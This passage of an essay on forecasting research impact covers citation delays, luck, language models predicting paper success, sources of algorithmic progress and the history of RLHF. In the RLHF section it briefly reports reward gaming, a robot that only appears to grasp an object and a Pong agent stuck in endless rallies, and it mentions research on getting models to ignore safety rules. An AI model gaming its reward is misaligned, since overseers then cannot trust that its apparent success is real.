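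Ke and colleagues calculated *B* for 22 million papers from all fields of science and social science, and found no gap in values between sleeping beauties and ordinary papers. A *B* of about 33 was enough for the top 1%, so the imaginary paper with 90 would qualify. The 15 papers with the highest values include Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on principal component analysis, the technique that Ren and colleagues used for their capability score, and a 1958 paper on a method for making graphitic oxide. Citations of Pearson's paper took off around 2002, and those of the 1958 paper around 2007, as interest in the related material graphene was growing.

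For about 80% of the 1,000 papers with the highest values, at least three quarters of the citations came from other fields. Wayne Zachary's 1977 study of a small social network, for example, went almost unnoticed for about 30 years, until network scientists adopted it as a standard test for methods of finding communities. Garfield's 1955 paper on citation indexes also became popular only around 2000, partly because of a debate about the misuse of impact factors.

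Citations can lag behind influence, since people may have used some of these methods for decades without citing the original paper. The pattern is still a problem for review before publication, because reviewers usually come from the paper's own field, and even an excellent reviewer in 1977 could not have foreseen the needs of a field that barely existed.

Research can take decades to affect technology. Abramo (2018), in *Revisiting the scientometric conceptualization of impact and its measurement*, describes two projects from the 1960s that tried to trace technologies back to basic science. Project Hindsight looked back 20 years and found very little contribution from basic science. Project TRACES connected six innovations to earlier basic research, but only by looking back much further. Methods spread much faster in AI, so these delays are probably a poor guide to how long an AI result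 takes to matter. But they show that a study covering a short period can miss real influence.

### How much luck limits any forecast

If success depends partly on chance, even a perfect judge of papers will make mistakes. Martin and colleagues express this with a simple model:

success = f(skill) + luck

They use "skill" broadly, for every stable feature of a thing that helps it succeed, including how well it suits its time and audience. Luck is everything else. The best possible forecaster knows the skill exactly and knows nothing about the luck. The share of the variation that this forecaster could explain is

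R² = 1 − (average variance among things of equal skill) / (total variance)

Suppose two strong papers receive 20 and 60 citations and two weak papers receive 0 and 40. A forecaster who can always tell strong papers from weak ones, but knows nothing else about them, does best by predicting each group's average, which is 40 for the strong papers and 20 for the weak ones. Each forecast is off by 20, so the squared errors add up to 1,600. Predicting the overall average of 30 for every paper would give squared errors of 100 + 900 + 900 + 100 = 2,000. R² is therefore 1 − 1,600/2,000 = 0.2. The forecaster explains only 20% of the variation in citations, and one weak paper still receives more citations than one of the strong ones.

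Martin and colleagues looked for the limit of prediction in practice by forecasting how often people would repost links on Twitter. They had data on 852 million tweets, far more than anyone has about scientific papers. Their best model reached an R² of 0.42, or 0.48 on a subset of tweets with complete information. Nearly all of this came from how often people had reposted the same user's earlier tweets. Information about the content alone explained less than 5% of the variation. Since adding more information hardly helped, they suspect that most of the remaining variation is chance, though they accept that a better model might explain some of it. In simulations, perfect knowledge allowed much better forecasts, but small errors in judging quality lowered the limit substantially.

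Nobody knows how accurately a paper's influence can be predicted. Researchers read a paper more carefully than most people read a tweet, so skill probably matters more to a paper's influence than to a tweet's. But forecasters have much less data on papers, and Martin and colleagues expect forecasts to be even less accurate where data are harder to obtain.

Luck affects forecasts about groups of papers much less than forecasts about single papers. In the example, the average of a thousand strong papers would be very close to 40, because good and bad luck would mostly cancel out. Martin and colleagues describe an earlier Twitter study in which a model explained about 34% of the variation between individual tweets, but its predictions matched group averages almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.98. Researchers could therefore be good at foreseeing the influence of a class of papers even if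 they remain poor at foreseeing the influence of each paper. Grouping helps less if one extraordinary paper accounts for most of a group's influence, because that paper's luck then affects the whole group's result.

### AI models as judges of importance

In 2026 several research groups tested whether language models can judge a paper's importance from its text, without early citations. A model that can do this could in principle screen thousands of papers a day before publication.

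Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, trained models on about 720,000 pairs of papers. They matched the papers in each pair by field and period, and rewarded the models for picking the one with more citations. Because language models often favour whichever option comes first, the team tested each pair in both orders and counted an answer only if it was right both times, so random guessing would score 25%.

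*SCIIMPACT* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used pairs of papers from the same field and year and asked each question once, so guessing scores 50%. *ReviewGuard* (Rasool, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to rate AI papers from 1 to 10, then tested whether higher ratings went with more citations among 2,365 papers that conferences had rejected and that later appeared elsewhere.

| Study | What the model reads | What it predicts | Result | Baselines |
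|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tong and colleagues | Titles, abstracts and dates of two papers | Which has more citations | 82.7% correct | 69.7% before training; 81.6% for GPT-5.4 Thinking |
| Zhu and colleagues | Titles and abstracts of two papers | Which has more citations | 69.9% correct | 63.0% before training; 68.8% for OpenAI's o4-mini |
| Rasool and colleagues | Title, abstract and opening pages of one paper | Its rank by citations among rejected papers | Rank correlation 0.78 on the 1,000 most cited; 0.61 on all 2,365 | 0.49 for the original reviewers on the 1,000 most cited |

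Special training may not be necessary. GPT-5.4 Thinking had none, yet it was right about 87.5% of the computer science pairs, against 83.5% for the model that Tong and colleagues trained. Their training did help with fields and measures it had not used, raising accuracy on biology preprints from 65% to 71%. It also helped when both papers in a pair came from the same computer scientist, so the model had learned more than which topics famous researchers work on.

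Zhu and colleagues also tested several kinds of influence other than citations. Their best trained model picked the paper with more references in patents 64% of the time, the AI model with more downloads 64% of the time, and the more popular of two code repositories 63% of the time. The model predicted these measures less accurately than it predicted citations, even though they are closer to what matters for a capability gain, which is whether people use the work.

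In a fourth test, *The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026), ten models scored 300 papers from six fields, none of them computer science. The correct score is an index with seven parts, such as novelty and breadth. Citations make up 29.5% of it and journal prestige 15.3%. In some versions of the test, the models could look papers up in bibliographic databases. They generally did better with this access, as one would expect, because such databases record citations. The test is useful for judging whether a model can assess published work, but it provides little evidence of whether the model could have predicted the work's influence.

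### Memory and hindsight

A model may seem to predict a paper's success when its training data already described that success. The citation pairs of Zhu and colleagues date from 2001 to 2020, so the models' training data could have included text about the more famous papers. Possibly because of this, the trained models picked a Nobel Prize-winning paper over another by the same scientist 90% of the time, compared with 75% for papers that had won ordinary best-paper awards. Zhu and colleagues accept that fame probably makes some of their questions easier, but argue that memorization cannot be the main factor because extra training on the task improved the scores so much. This is weak evidence, since the extra training may have taught the models to use what they had memorized.

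Tong and colleagues have a better check, because some of their test papers appeared between September and December 2025, after the release of the model they started from. Training raised accuracy on these papers from 69.6% to 81.4%, and this improvement cannot come from remembering the papers. But they counted citations in July 2026, less than a year after the papers came out. The result is good evidence that a model can predict which papers will be popular at first, but it doesn't show whether a model can predict which papers will become useful only after ten years.

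Hindsight can also enter through the training data. Rasool and colleagues built ReviewGuard on a language model with a cutoff date of June 2024, and they report a correlation of 0.65 on papers that first appeared after that date. But they trained ReviewGuard on citation counts from December 2025 for other papers in the same field. It could have learned from these counts which topics became fashionable in 2024 and 2025, which a forecaster in mid-2024 would not have known. They say that a fair test would require training a new model only on information available at the time, which they have not yet done.

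### Easy comparisons and rare papers

These tests also exclude pairs of papers with similar citation counts. In the main test by Tong and colleagues, the more-cited paper had at least 32 more citations than the other and at least twice as many. Zhu and colleagues also required a twofold difference. Such gaps make sense if the aim is to tell a hit from an ordinary paper, but accuracy would be lower on randomly chosen pairs.

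The selection behind ReviewGuard's highest correlation, 0.78, is more troubling because Rasool and colleagues chose those 1,000 papers by looking at the citations that the model was supposed to predict. On all 2,365 papers, the correlation was 0.61. The reviewers' correlation of 0.49 is also hard to reconcile with their ratings, which averaged 5.3 for the 100 most-cited of the 1,000 papers and 5.1 for the 100 least-cited. Such a small difference would suggest a correlation much closer to zero. The model's advantage over human reviewers is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

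ReviewGuard did poorly on the most-cited papers, which matter most here. It gave a rating of 7 or more to only 9.5% of the top 211 (about 20 papers), compared with 1.4% (3 papers) for the original reviewers. One of its successes was MMBench, a set of test questions for AI models that interpret images. ReviewGuard gave it 7.70, while the reviewers had given it an average of 5.25, and it had 1,618 citations by the end of 2025. But MMBench was already online in 2023, so the underlying language model may have been trained on it. An editor could catch more of the important papers by lowering the threshold, but would also get more false alarms.

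A rough calculation shows how many false alarms to expect. Take the imaginary conference of 10,000 papers, 20 of which will contribute to a dangerous capability. Suppose a model ranks a randomly chosen important paper above a randomly chosen ordinary one 82.7% of the time, the accuracy Tong and colleagues report for citations. Suppose also that its scores for both groups follow bell curves of equal width.

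| Papers flagged | Important papers caught (of 20) | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 3 | 3% |
| 1,000 | about 10 | 1% |
| 5,200 | about 18 | 0.4% |

On these assumptions, the model does somewhat better than the authors at ICML, whose favourites would have included about 15 of the 20 among 5,200 papers. But even the shortest list contains about 97 harmless papers for every 3 important ones, which is accurate enough for choosing papers to re-examine but not for deciding which to withhold. The calculation also assumes that the model is as accurate at identifying dangerous papers as it is at identifying popular ones.

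Using such a model for real decisions might make it less accurate, because its only evidence is text that authors control. Rasool and colleagues did not test whether authors could raise their scores by rewriting an abstract. Authors who feared that a high score would delay their paper would instead want a low one, and could probably make an important method sound dull.

An abstract also helps the model a lot, because its authors have already identified their main result. A model may do less well when it has to identify that result itself. In November 2026, the research group Epoch AI reported that models struggled to pick out the key findings in research tasks (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). As AI systems do more of the research, laboratories may want them to report dangerous results as soon as they find them. A system that overlooks its most important finding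 cannot report it, even if it is good at guessing which of two abstracts will be cited more.

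## Which innovations made AI more capable, and whether anyone could tell

Citations show which papers researchers noticed. To find out which innovations made AI systems more capable, researchers estimate each innovation's compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which it cuts the computation needed to reach a given performance. If training a language model to some standard takes $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations with an old method and $2.5 \times 10^{20}$ with a new one, the new method's compute-equivalent gain is 4.

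For language models, performance usually means the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. If a new method's gain is $f(C)$, it reaches the same loss with $C/f(C)$ training operations as the old method does with $C$. When $f(C)$ is the same for every $C$, one small experiment is enough to measure it. An innovation is scale-dependent if its gain changes with $C$, and researchers may then learn little from a small experiment about its effect in a large model.

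### Two changes behind most of the progress

In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues used data on hundreds of language models to estimate that better methods had made training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace this gain to particular innovations. They ran ablations, experiments that replace one part of a model with an alternative, often an older one, and measure how much more computation the model then needs. Their test model was a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, the numbers that a network learns.

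| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Normalising (rescaling) the numbers before each processing step instead of after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW instead of SGD, two rules for adjusting the parameters during training | 1.67 |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding, two ways to represent the order of words | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU, two functions applied inside each layer | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm instead of layer normalisation, two ways to rescale the numbers | 1.09 |
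| Different schedules for the size of the adjustments | under 1.05 |

Gundlach and colleagues also compared the modern Transformer with a long short-term memory network (LSTM), the kind of network it replaced in language modelling. Multiplying the separate estimates for all the improvements, including the switch to the Transformer, gave a combined factor of 21.7, but measuring the whole change at once gave only 7.9. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine might perform worse there than it did in a Model T, so swapping only the engine exaggerates how much it matters.

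The researchers then added published estimates for better data and other innovations that they could not easily test, but the total was still about 76, hundreds of times too small. They attribute most of the shortfall to two of the changes, whose effects depend on scale.

One innovation is the switch from the LSTM to the Transformer. The other is a change in how developers divide computation between a larger model and more training text. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most of any increase in computation into a larger model. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that developers should increase model size and training text in equal proportion, a rule named after their model, Chinchilla.

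Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, at 2023 computing budgets of about $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ operations, the switch to the Transformer contributed a factor of 352, the Chinchilla rule a factor of 3.7, and everything else they counted a factor of 2.6, for a total of about 3,360. Because these factors multiply, the fair way to divide the credit is by their logarithms. By that measure, the Transformer accounts for 72% of the reconstructed gain and the Chinchilla rule for 16%, or 88% together.

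### Gains that small experiments do not show

Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes. They subtracted 1.9 from each loss, because they estimated that no model could get below that when text is not fully predictable. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the Transformer to reach an adjusted loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5, which takes a larger training run.

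The adjusted loss fell in proportion to $C^{-0.093}$ for the Transformer and $C^{-0.067}$ for the LSTM. Setting the two losses equal shows how the gain grows with the Transformer's computation:

$$\text{gain} \propto C^{\,0.093/0.067\,-\,1} \approx C^{0.39}$$

Each tenfold increase in computation therefore multiplies the Transformer's advantage by about 2.4.

The Transformer was ahead even in the smallest experiments, and Gundlach and colleagues put its advantage at about 77-fold at 2017 budgets. Researchers at the time could tell that it was better, but they could not have learned from a test at one size how much its lead would grow.

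The Chinchilla rule would have been much harder to spot. With a budget of $10^{21}$ operations, Kaplan's rule calls for a model of about 7.7 billion parameters and 21 billion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one). The Chinchilla rule calls for about 1.8 billion parameters and 91 billion tokens. Gundlach and colleagues give a formula for the gain from switching, which yields these values:

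| Training computation | Gain from the Chinchilla rule |
|---|---|
| $10^{19}$ | 1.0 |
| $10^{21}$ | 1.8 |
| $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ | 3.7 |
| $10^{23}$ | 7.3 |

A researcher who compared the two rules at $10^{19}$ operations would have found no difference. This helps explain the mistake by Kaplan's team, which later studies attribute partly to the small models in their experiments. The team specialized in how models behave at larger sizes, and it still took two years for another group to publish the correction.

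Small experiments can also make a method look too good. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites a study which found that filtering out low-quality text before training helps when computation is scarce but hurts when there is enough of it. An author who tests a method for capability gains before publishing, as Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend, would learn its effect only at the scales the author has enough computation to test.

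Scale dependence also affects how long a laboratory can delay an innovation by withholding it. Forethought argues that scale-dependent innovations become easier to find as training runs grow, because their advantage becomes too large to miss. If nobody had discovered the Transformer by 2026, even a badly built one might have beaten the LSTM a hundredfold. A laboratory that withheld such a method would probably delay its discovery only until ordinary experiments became large enough to reveal it.

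For the same reason, Forethought thinks governments have less need to restrict research if they have already capped training runs. It calculates that training efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every 7 if computation had been fixed at $10^{18}$ operations. At the slower rate, better methods would take about 7 years instead of 4.2 to make up for the hundredfold gap between the two limits in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty.

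### How far to trust the reconstruction

These conclusions depend on a long extrapolation. The Transformers in the scaling experiments had at most 29 million parameters and the LSTMs at most 20.5 million. Gundlach and colleagues fitted curves to runs of about $10^{16}$ operations or more, then extended them about a millionfold. When they adjusted the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they made the same adjustment another way, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million. The two scale-dependent changes made up most of the gain in every case, so their share is more certain than the total.

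The comparison may also understate how well LSTMs can perform. Researchers have spent years learning how to train large Transformers, while Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. Better training settings might narrow the gap.

Ho, whose 2024 estimate they were trying to explain, finds scale dependence plausible but calls the extrapolation heroic. In the Epoch AI article, he accepts that his earlier estimate of progress may be badly off. It assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time, and a critic has argued that correcting this could make the growth rate up to nine times slower. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, it should not be reassuring that three estimates all show efficiency doubling every six to eight months, because they measure different things.

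Ho suspects that better training data explains much of the gain, and an experiment from September 2026 supports this. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined the published model designs of 2019 to 2025 with the public datasets of the same years. They trained models using up to $10^{19}$ operations and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. Over the six years, better data gave a 12.0-fold gain and better model designs a 3.7-fold gain.

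The two results are compatible, since a scale-dependent design would show little of its advantage at $10^{19}$ operations. Patel and Han also started from GPT-2, which was already a Transformer, so they could not have measured the switch from the LSTM. They add that much model research was valuable mainly because it made larger training runs possible, for example by keeping a run from breaking down. A compute-equivalent gain measured on small models does not capture this benefit.

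Forethought thinks the share of scale-dependent changes may exceed 88%. Gundlach and colleagues assigned a constant twofold gain to mixture-of-experts designs, in which each token uses only part of the network. But Forethought cites two studies in which the gain grew with computation. One found a sevenfold gain at $10^{22}$ operations, and the other found a twentyfold gain at $10^{20}$.

All these figures are about pretraining, the first and longest stage, in which a model learns to predict text. The reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues also stops in 2023 and leaves out the reinforcement learning behind today's reasoning models, which Forethought thinks is probably the largest single advance of the last few years. This technique may be scale-dependent too, because training can only reinforce successes if the model sometimes succeeds. Ho thinks reasoning training would probably have been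 a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2, so someone who tried it in 2019 could reasonably have concluded that it did not work.

### Improvements that shrank on retesting

Most published improvements do not work well outside the original experiments. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) rebuilt more than 40 variants of the Transformer in the same software and trained them with the same settings. Their standard model had 223 million parameters. Most of the changes did not meaningfully improve performance. The ones that helped were mainly small adjustments, changes that made the model larger or slower, and methods whose inventors had used the same software.

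To check that they had built the variants correctly, the researchers asked the creators of 12 techniques to review their code. Six replied, and all confirmed that it was correct. Narang and colleagues also tried 25 configurations of one disappointing design, the Universal Transformer. Only two beat their first attempt, and the best had a loss of 2.265, still worse than the ordinary Transformer's 2.182.

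In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (2026), Zhao, Lu and colleagues repeated the exercise with newer ideas and larger models. They tested 19 changes, almost all from publications that had reported an improvement, on a model with 1.2 billion parameters. They first trained the unchanged model three times to see how much its average score on 12 standard tests varied by chance. Six changes raised the score by more than chance would readily explain, six lowered it, and seven made no clear difference.

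Even if nothing works, 19 comparisons at the usual 5% threshold have a 62% chance of producing at least one false positive ($1 - 0.95^{19}$). After Zhao and colleagues corrected for this, two improvements remained statistically significant, and one of those caused training to break down in a 3-billion-parameter model.

These results give a rough base rate for the first of the four forecasts behind a decision to publish, whether a method will work elsewhere. On the more generous count, 6 of 19 changes did (32%). If the other three forecasts each have an 80% chance of turning out in favor of withholding, the chance that withholding a paper averts harm is $0.32 \times 0.8^3$, or about 16%, compared with 41% when all four were at 80%. Zhao and colleagues chose the 19 changes to cover several kinds of modification, so the rate for all published methods could differ.

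A failed retest is not conclusive either. In March 2026 the developers of the Kimi models published a new way of connecting a network's layers and reported benefits in a large mixture-of-experts model. When Zhao and colleagues tried a version of it at 1.2 billion parameters, the average score fell by 6 percentage points. A retest at this size cannot show whether the method is worthless in general or helps only in large models. Zhao and colleagues also kept all training settings fixed, which disadvantages any method that needs different ones.

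The ranking of the successful changes also shifted with model size. Zhao and colleagues tested seven promising changes at 3 billion parameters, and all seven still scored above the unchanged model. But the change that had ranked first of the seven at the smaller size came sixth, and one whose effect had been indistinguishable from noise came first. They trained the larger unchanged model only once, so an unlucky run would have made all seven changes look better than they were.

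How important a change seems also depends on how its effect is measured. One change replaced softmax, the function that divides a model's attention among words, with a simpler function. It raised the loss by only 2.4% but lowered the average test score by 16 percentage points. Anyone who looked only at loss, as is usual in studies of compute-equivalent gain, would have thought the change barely hurt the model.

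Even well-established comparisons can change when researchers choose the settings more carefully. Many researchers believed that SGD was inherently worse than Adam, a close relative of AdamW, for training Transformers. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2025 paper that found only a very small gap with the right settings, but they still measured a 1.67-fold difference in their own work.

### Where the standard parts came from

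Some small changes did become standard. Patel and Han's example of a 2025 model design is OLMo 2, a model anyone can download. It includes several of these changes, which first appeared in quite different places.

- RMSNorm first appeared in a 2019 paper by Zhang and Sennrich at NeurIPS.
- SwiGLU comes from a 2020 preprint by Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the Transformer.
- QK-normalisation, which rescales the numbers that a model compares when it decides which words to attend to, comes from a 2020 paper by Henry and colleagues. It appeared in the companion volume to EMNLP, a conference on language processing.

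Narang and colleagues had tested RMSNorm and SwiGLU by February 2021. RMSNorm lowered the loss slightly and made training about 5% faster. SwiGLU had the lowest loss of any change that did not make the model larger. So a year after Shazeer's preprint, a controlled test had identified a component that many later models use. Shazeer was one of the testers, which may have helped SwiGLU, but the test is still good evidence that experiments can identify useful components early. However, the test came too late to inform the decision to publish SwiGLU.

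The benefit of QK-normalisation took longer to become clear. In the 2026 retest, it raised the smaller model's average score by only half a percentage point, which was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The larger model gained 1.4 points. A reviewer in 2020 would have had little reason to single it out.

Researchers still disagree about how much rotary encoding, another part of OLMo 2, contributes. A 2021 post on the blog of EleutherAI, an open research group, reported a 10% to 30% gain in training efficiency. Gundlach and colleagues measured 44%, and a 2025 study estimated 70%. If the size of an improvement is this uncertain years after people adopted it, we can hardly expect an author to know it in advance.

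A useful detail can also be hidden in a paper about something else. Normalising before each processing step produced the largest gain in the ablations, and Narang and colleagues wrote in 2021 that all current Transformers did it. They credit two papers, one of which, by Baevski and Auli, is mainly about representing rare words with fewer parameters. When Narang and colleagues tested that main idea, the loss rose from 1.838 to 1.899, though the model was also somewhat smaller. A reviewer who judged the paper by its abstract would have assessed the rare-word method instead of the normalisation.

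Other methods are released without first going through a conference, so reviewers have no chance to stop them. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025), for example, cites Muon, a newer rule for adjusting a model's parameters, as a 2024 post on one of its inventors' websites.

### Can experts pick the better idea?

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested whether experienced researchers can tell from a description which idea will work, without running experiments, which can be slow and misleading. They used pairs of ideas for the same goal, such as two ways of getting a model to ignore its safety rules. Both ideas in a pair came from the results of a single paper. The better idea was the one that won on more of that paper's benchmarks, with at least three benchmarks per pair.

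Wen and colleagues recruited 25 researchers, five for each of five topics in language processing, who had published an average of nearly 19 papers. Each researcher spent about nine minutes on each pair of ideas, and each panel's answer was its majority vote. The panels picked the better idea in 48.9% of 45 pairs, which is about chance. Using only the best researcher's answers on each topic raised this to 60.0%, but that figure is too high because Wen and colleagues chose those researchers after seeing the results.

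The experts also agreed with one another little more than they would have by chance. On average, each sided with the panel's majority 75.1% of the time. Five people voting by coin toss would side with their majority 68.75% of the time, because each person's own vote counts towards it.

Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and let it search older papers. It did better than the experts, getting 64.4% of the 45 pairs right. It got 77% of the full set of 1,585 right, so the 45 were harder than average. Each test pair included an idea newer than the model's training data. The model had to give the same answer whichever idea came first, a stricter standard than the experts faced. It also got 63.6% of 33 unpublished pairs right, which could not have been in its training data.

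The sample of 45 is too small to show that experts have no skill. With so few pairs, panels that are right 60% of the time in the long run could easily score 48.9%. Nine minutes is also much less time than a researcher would spend before starting a project. But the result still counts against proposals that rely on a quick expert reading of a method, because the panels had an easier task. They knew that one of two ideas had won and only had to say which.

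A follow-up in May 2026 suggests that this skill does not require a large model. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) collected 11,488 pairs from public rankings of AI methods and trained a model with 8 billion parameters. It was right on 77.1% of the test pairs, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without special training. Models again had to give the same answer when the order of a pair was swapped, so random guessing would score about 25%.

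This test required less forecasting than the first. Mule and colleagues trained and tested on different ideas from the same years, so the model could learn which kinds of method were succeeding at the time. Their best model scored 67.5% on the pairs that Wen and colleagues had collected, but none scored above 49.1% on newer pairs from outside language processing, such as speech synthesis. That is still better than guessing, but the drop suggests that much of the skill was knowledge of one field.

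Both studies also use published results as the ground truth. Narang and colleagues found that such results often fail to hold in other settings, so a model may partly be learning which methods look good in papers. Picking the better of two methods also doesn't require predicting how large its advantage is or whether it will grow. A good forecaster in 2017 would have picked the Transformer over the LSTM, but that answer would have earned the same score whether the eventual gain was 8-fold or 352-fold.

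### Research that was openly about capability

Predicting which kinds of research would make AI more capable was much easier. Kaplan and colleagues called their 2020 paper *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, and the Chinchilla paper is called *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. A 2021 paper on mixture-of-experts designs has "Scaling to Trillion Parameter Models" in its title. These researchers were openly looking for ways to get more from larger models, even if some had other motives too, including safety. An official could have recognized these papers as capabilities research without understanding the mathematics.

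A restriction on research into scaling and efficiency would have covered the Chinchilla rule, which accounts for 16% of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues reconstruct. To also cover the Transformer, which accounts for 72%, the restriction would have had to include new general-purpose network designs, even those presented as tools for translation. Many designs in that wider category fail. Zhao and colleagues count about 5 meaningful improvements among the 40 or more changes in the 2021 retest, so flagging every change as one that works would have had a precision of roughly 12%.

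The 12% figure is low, but about 60 times the 0.2% base rate at the imaginary conference. False alarms would also do less harm here than in most fields, because the public loses little if a network design that helps nobody is delayed. But the 12% refers to methods that make AI more capable, and only some of those would bring dangerous capabilities closer.

Recall would be the larger problem. A category built around designs and scaling would miss work on training data, which gave the larger gain in Patel and Han's experiment, as well as prompting techniques and useful details in papers on other subjects. Adding all of these would make the category cover much of machine learning.

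Companies that can afford large experiments are better placed to judge single results than outside reviewers, because they can test a method at several sizes and see whether its advantage grows. Gundlach and colleagues point out that these companies also benefit most from scale-dependent methods, so the people most likely to recognise such a method early have a strong commercial reason to use it.

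## Whether AI researchers foresaw the uses of their own work

Most researchers in the studies above had no particular reason to think about danger. Some AI researchers did, because they worked on safety or had publicly warned about misuse, so their record is a fairer test of foresight. The test has to use what they wrote at the time, because people who recall their expectations years later know how things turned out, and some have a reputation to defend.

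### Learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system by asking people which of two outputs they prefer. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to collect rewards, which a programmer usually defines with a formula. It is hard to write a good formula for scrambling an egg, and a system may earn high rewards from a bad one without doing what the programmer wanted.

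Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, replaced the formula with a second neural network, the reward model. The system acts in a video game or controls a simulated robot. A person watches pairs of clips, each lasting one or two seconds, and picks the better clip in each pair. The reward model learns to predict these choices, and the system trains on the rewards it predicts. If R₁ and R₂ are the total predicted rewards for two clips, then:

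$$P(\text{person prefers clip 1}) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}}$$

If the model predicts a reward of 2 for the first clip and 1 for the second, it gives a 73% chance that the person will choose the first. If people keep choosing the second, training raises its predicted reward.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 human comparisons, which took less than an hour. The researchers also spent two hours writing a formula for the same trick, but the resulting backflip was less elegant. Other researchers had trained systems on human feedback before, but not for tasks this complex.

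### What the authors wrote in 2017

OpenAI presented learning from human preferences as a step towards safe AI and as typical of its safety team's work. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" begins with the method's usefulness. Christiano and colleagues wanted reinforcement learning systems to work on tasks whose goals are hard to specify, which they thought would "greatly expand the possible impact of deep RL". They also thought that communicating our real goals to such systems would help with concerns about misalignment. So they knew from the start that the method could make AI both safer and more useful.

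They also looked for ways it could go wrong. In one test, a robot meant to grasp an object instead put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) describes a system that learned to play endless rallies in the game Pong because the human feedback had stopped too early. But neither the announcements nor the paper discuss whether a method that works well might bring dangerous AI closer by making AI more profitable.

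None of the three predicts a chatbot either. Leike and colleagues did suggest letting people give feedback in ordinary language, but the system receiving that feedback could still be a robot.

In 2023 Christiano wrote that he had planned to move on to language models early. By his account, he and a colleague built a prototype in mid-2017 using an LSTM, the kind of network that the Transformer replaced, but it did not look promising enough to scale up. He had hoped to finish a version with language models in the first half of 2018. This is a recollection, but *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) makes it believable, since OpenAI did get the method working on language models, though later than he had hoped. The results were modest, and the summarisation models were essentially "smart copiers" that mostly copied text from the original articles. A reviewer who saw only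 that paper would have had little reason to expect a product that millions of people wanted.

### From InstructGPT to ChatGPT

By March 2022 the commercial value was much easier to see. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 trained with RLHF. For OpenAI's customers, RLHF improved helpfulness more than making the model 100 times larger did. It was also cheap. Training the largest InstructGPT model with RLHF took 60 petaflop/s-days of computation, about 1.6% of the 3,640 that GPT-3 had needed. (A petaflop/s-day is a day's work for a computer that does $10^{15}$ operations a second.)

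The researchers presented the low cost as good news for safety, because developers are more likely to adopt an alignment technique that costs little. The low cost was also the main evidence for a capabilities externality, and they published it almost nine months before ChatGPT's release. Hendrycks and Mazeika warned about training on human preferences in the same year.

The kind of test Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend could still have missed the gain from RLHF. RLHF at first lowered the model's scores on several public benchmarks. The team mostly fixed this by mixing in some of the original text-prediction training, but InstructGPT still scored below GPT-3 on translation and two reading comprehension tests. Someone who measured capability with those benchmarks would have concluded that RLHF made the model slightly worse, while customers found it far more useful. The researchers did notice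 one effect that mattered for misuse. When asked for toxic text, InstructGPT produced much more toxic output than GPT-3 because it was better at doing what people asked.

In November 2022, OpenAI (2022) launched ChatGPT as a free "research preview". It had trained the model with the same methods as InstructGPT, with slight differences in data collection. The underlying model came from a series that had finished training early that year. Jan Leike, who co-wrote the 2017 paper and was by then at OpenAI, later said that ChatGPT was not fundamentally more capable than what the company already had, and that developers had been able to use the same basic models for almost a year.

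Even people at OpenAI seem to have underestimated how quickly ChatGPT would gain users. In a press account quoted by Willison (2023), some employees bet on how many people would use it in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, and OpenAI's president reported a million users within five days. The story comes from one employee, and the company had not asked anyone for a careful forecast. But the employees could use the finished system and had to predict only a week ahead, and the best guess was too low by a factor of ten. Analysts estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January 2023.

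### The dispute over what RLHF changed

In early 2023, Christiano defended his work on RLHF. He expected safety research in general to account for a small part of total capability gains, because safety researchers are few and are not trying to speed up progress. He also thought companies would have adopted RLHF anyway once it became profitable, and that imitation learning (training a model on examples of good answers) worked nearly as well.

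His wild guess was that the effect of his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 was a few tenths of a percent of AI progress during that time, or a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is 4.4 days.

In return, he thought, the field got a basic method it needed before it could study harder problems. Researchers can argue about how RLHF will eventually fail, but they learn more by building it and watching what happens. Several more ambitious proposals for supervising AI also use a reward model. He added that holding RLHF back might not gain much time, because people would underestimate what models could do and then catch up quickly when they noticed.

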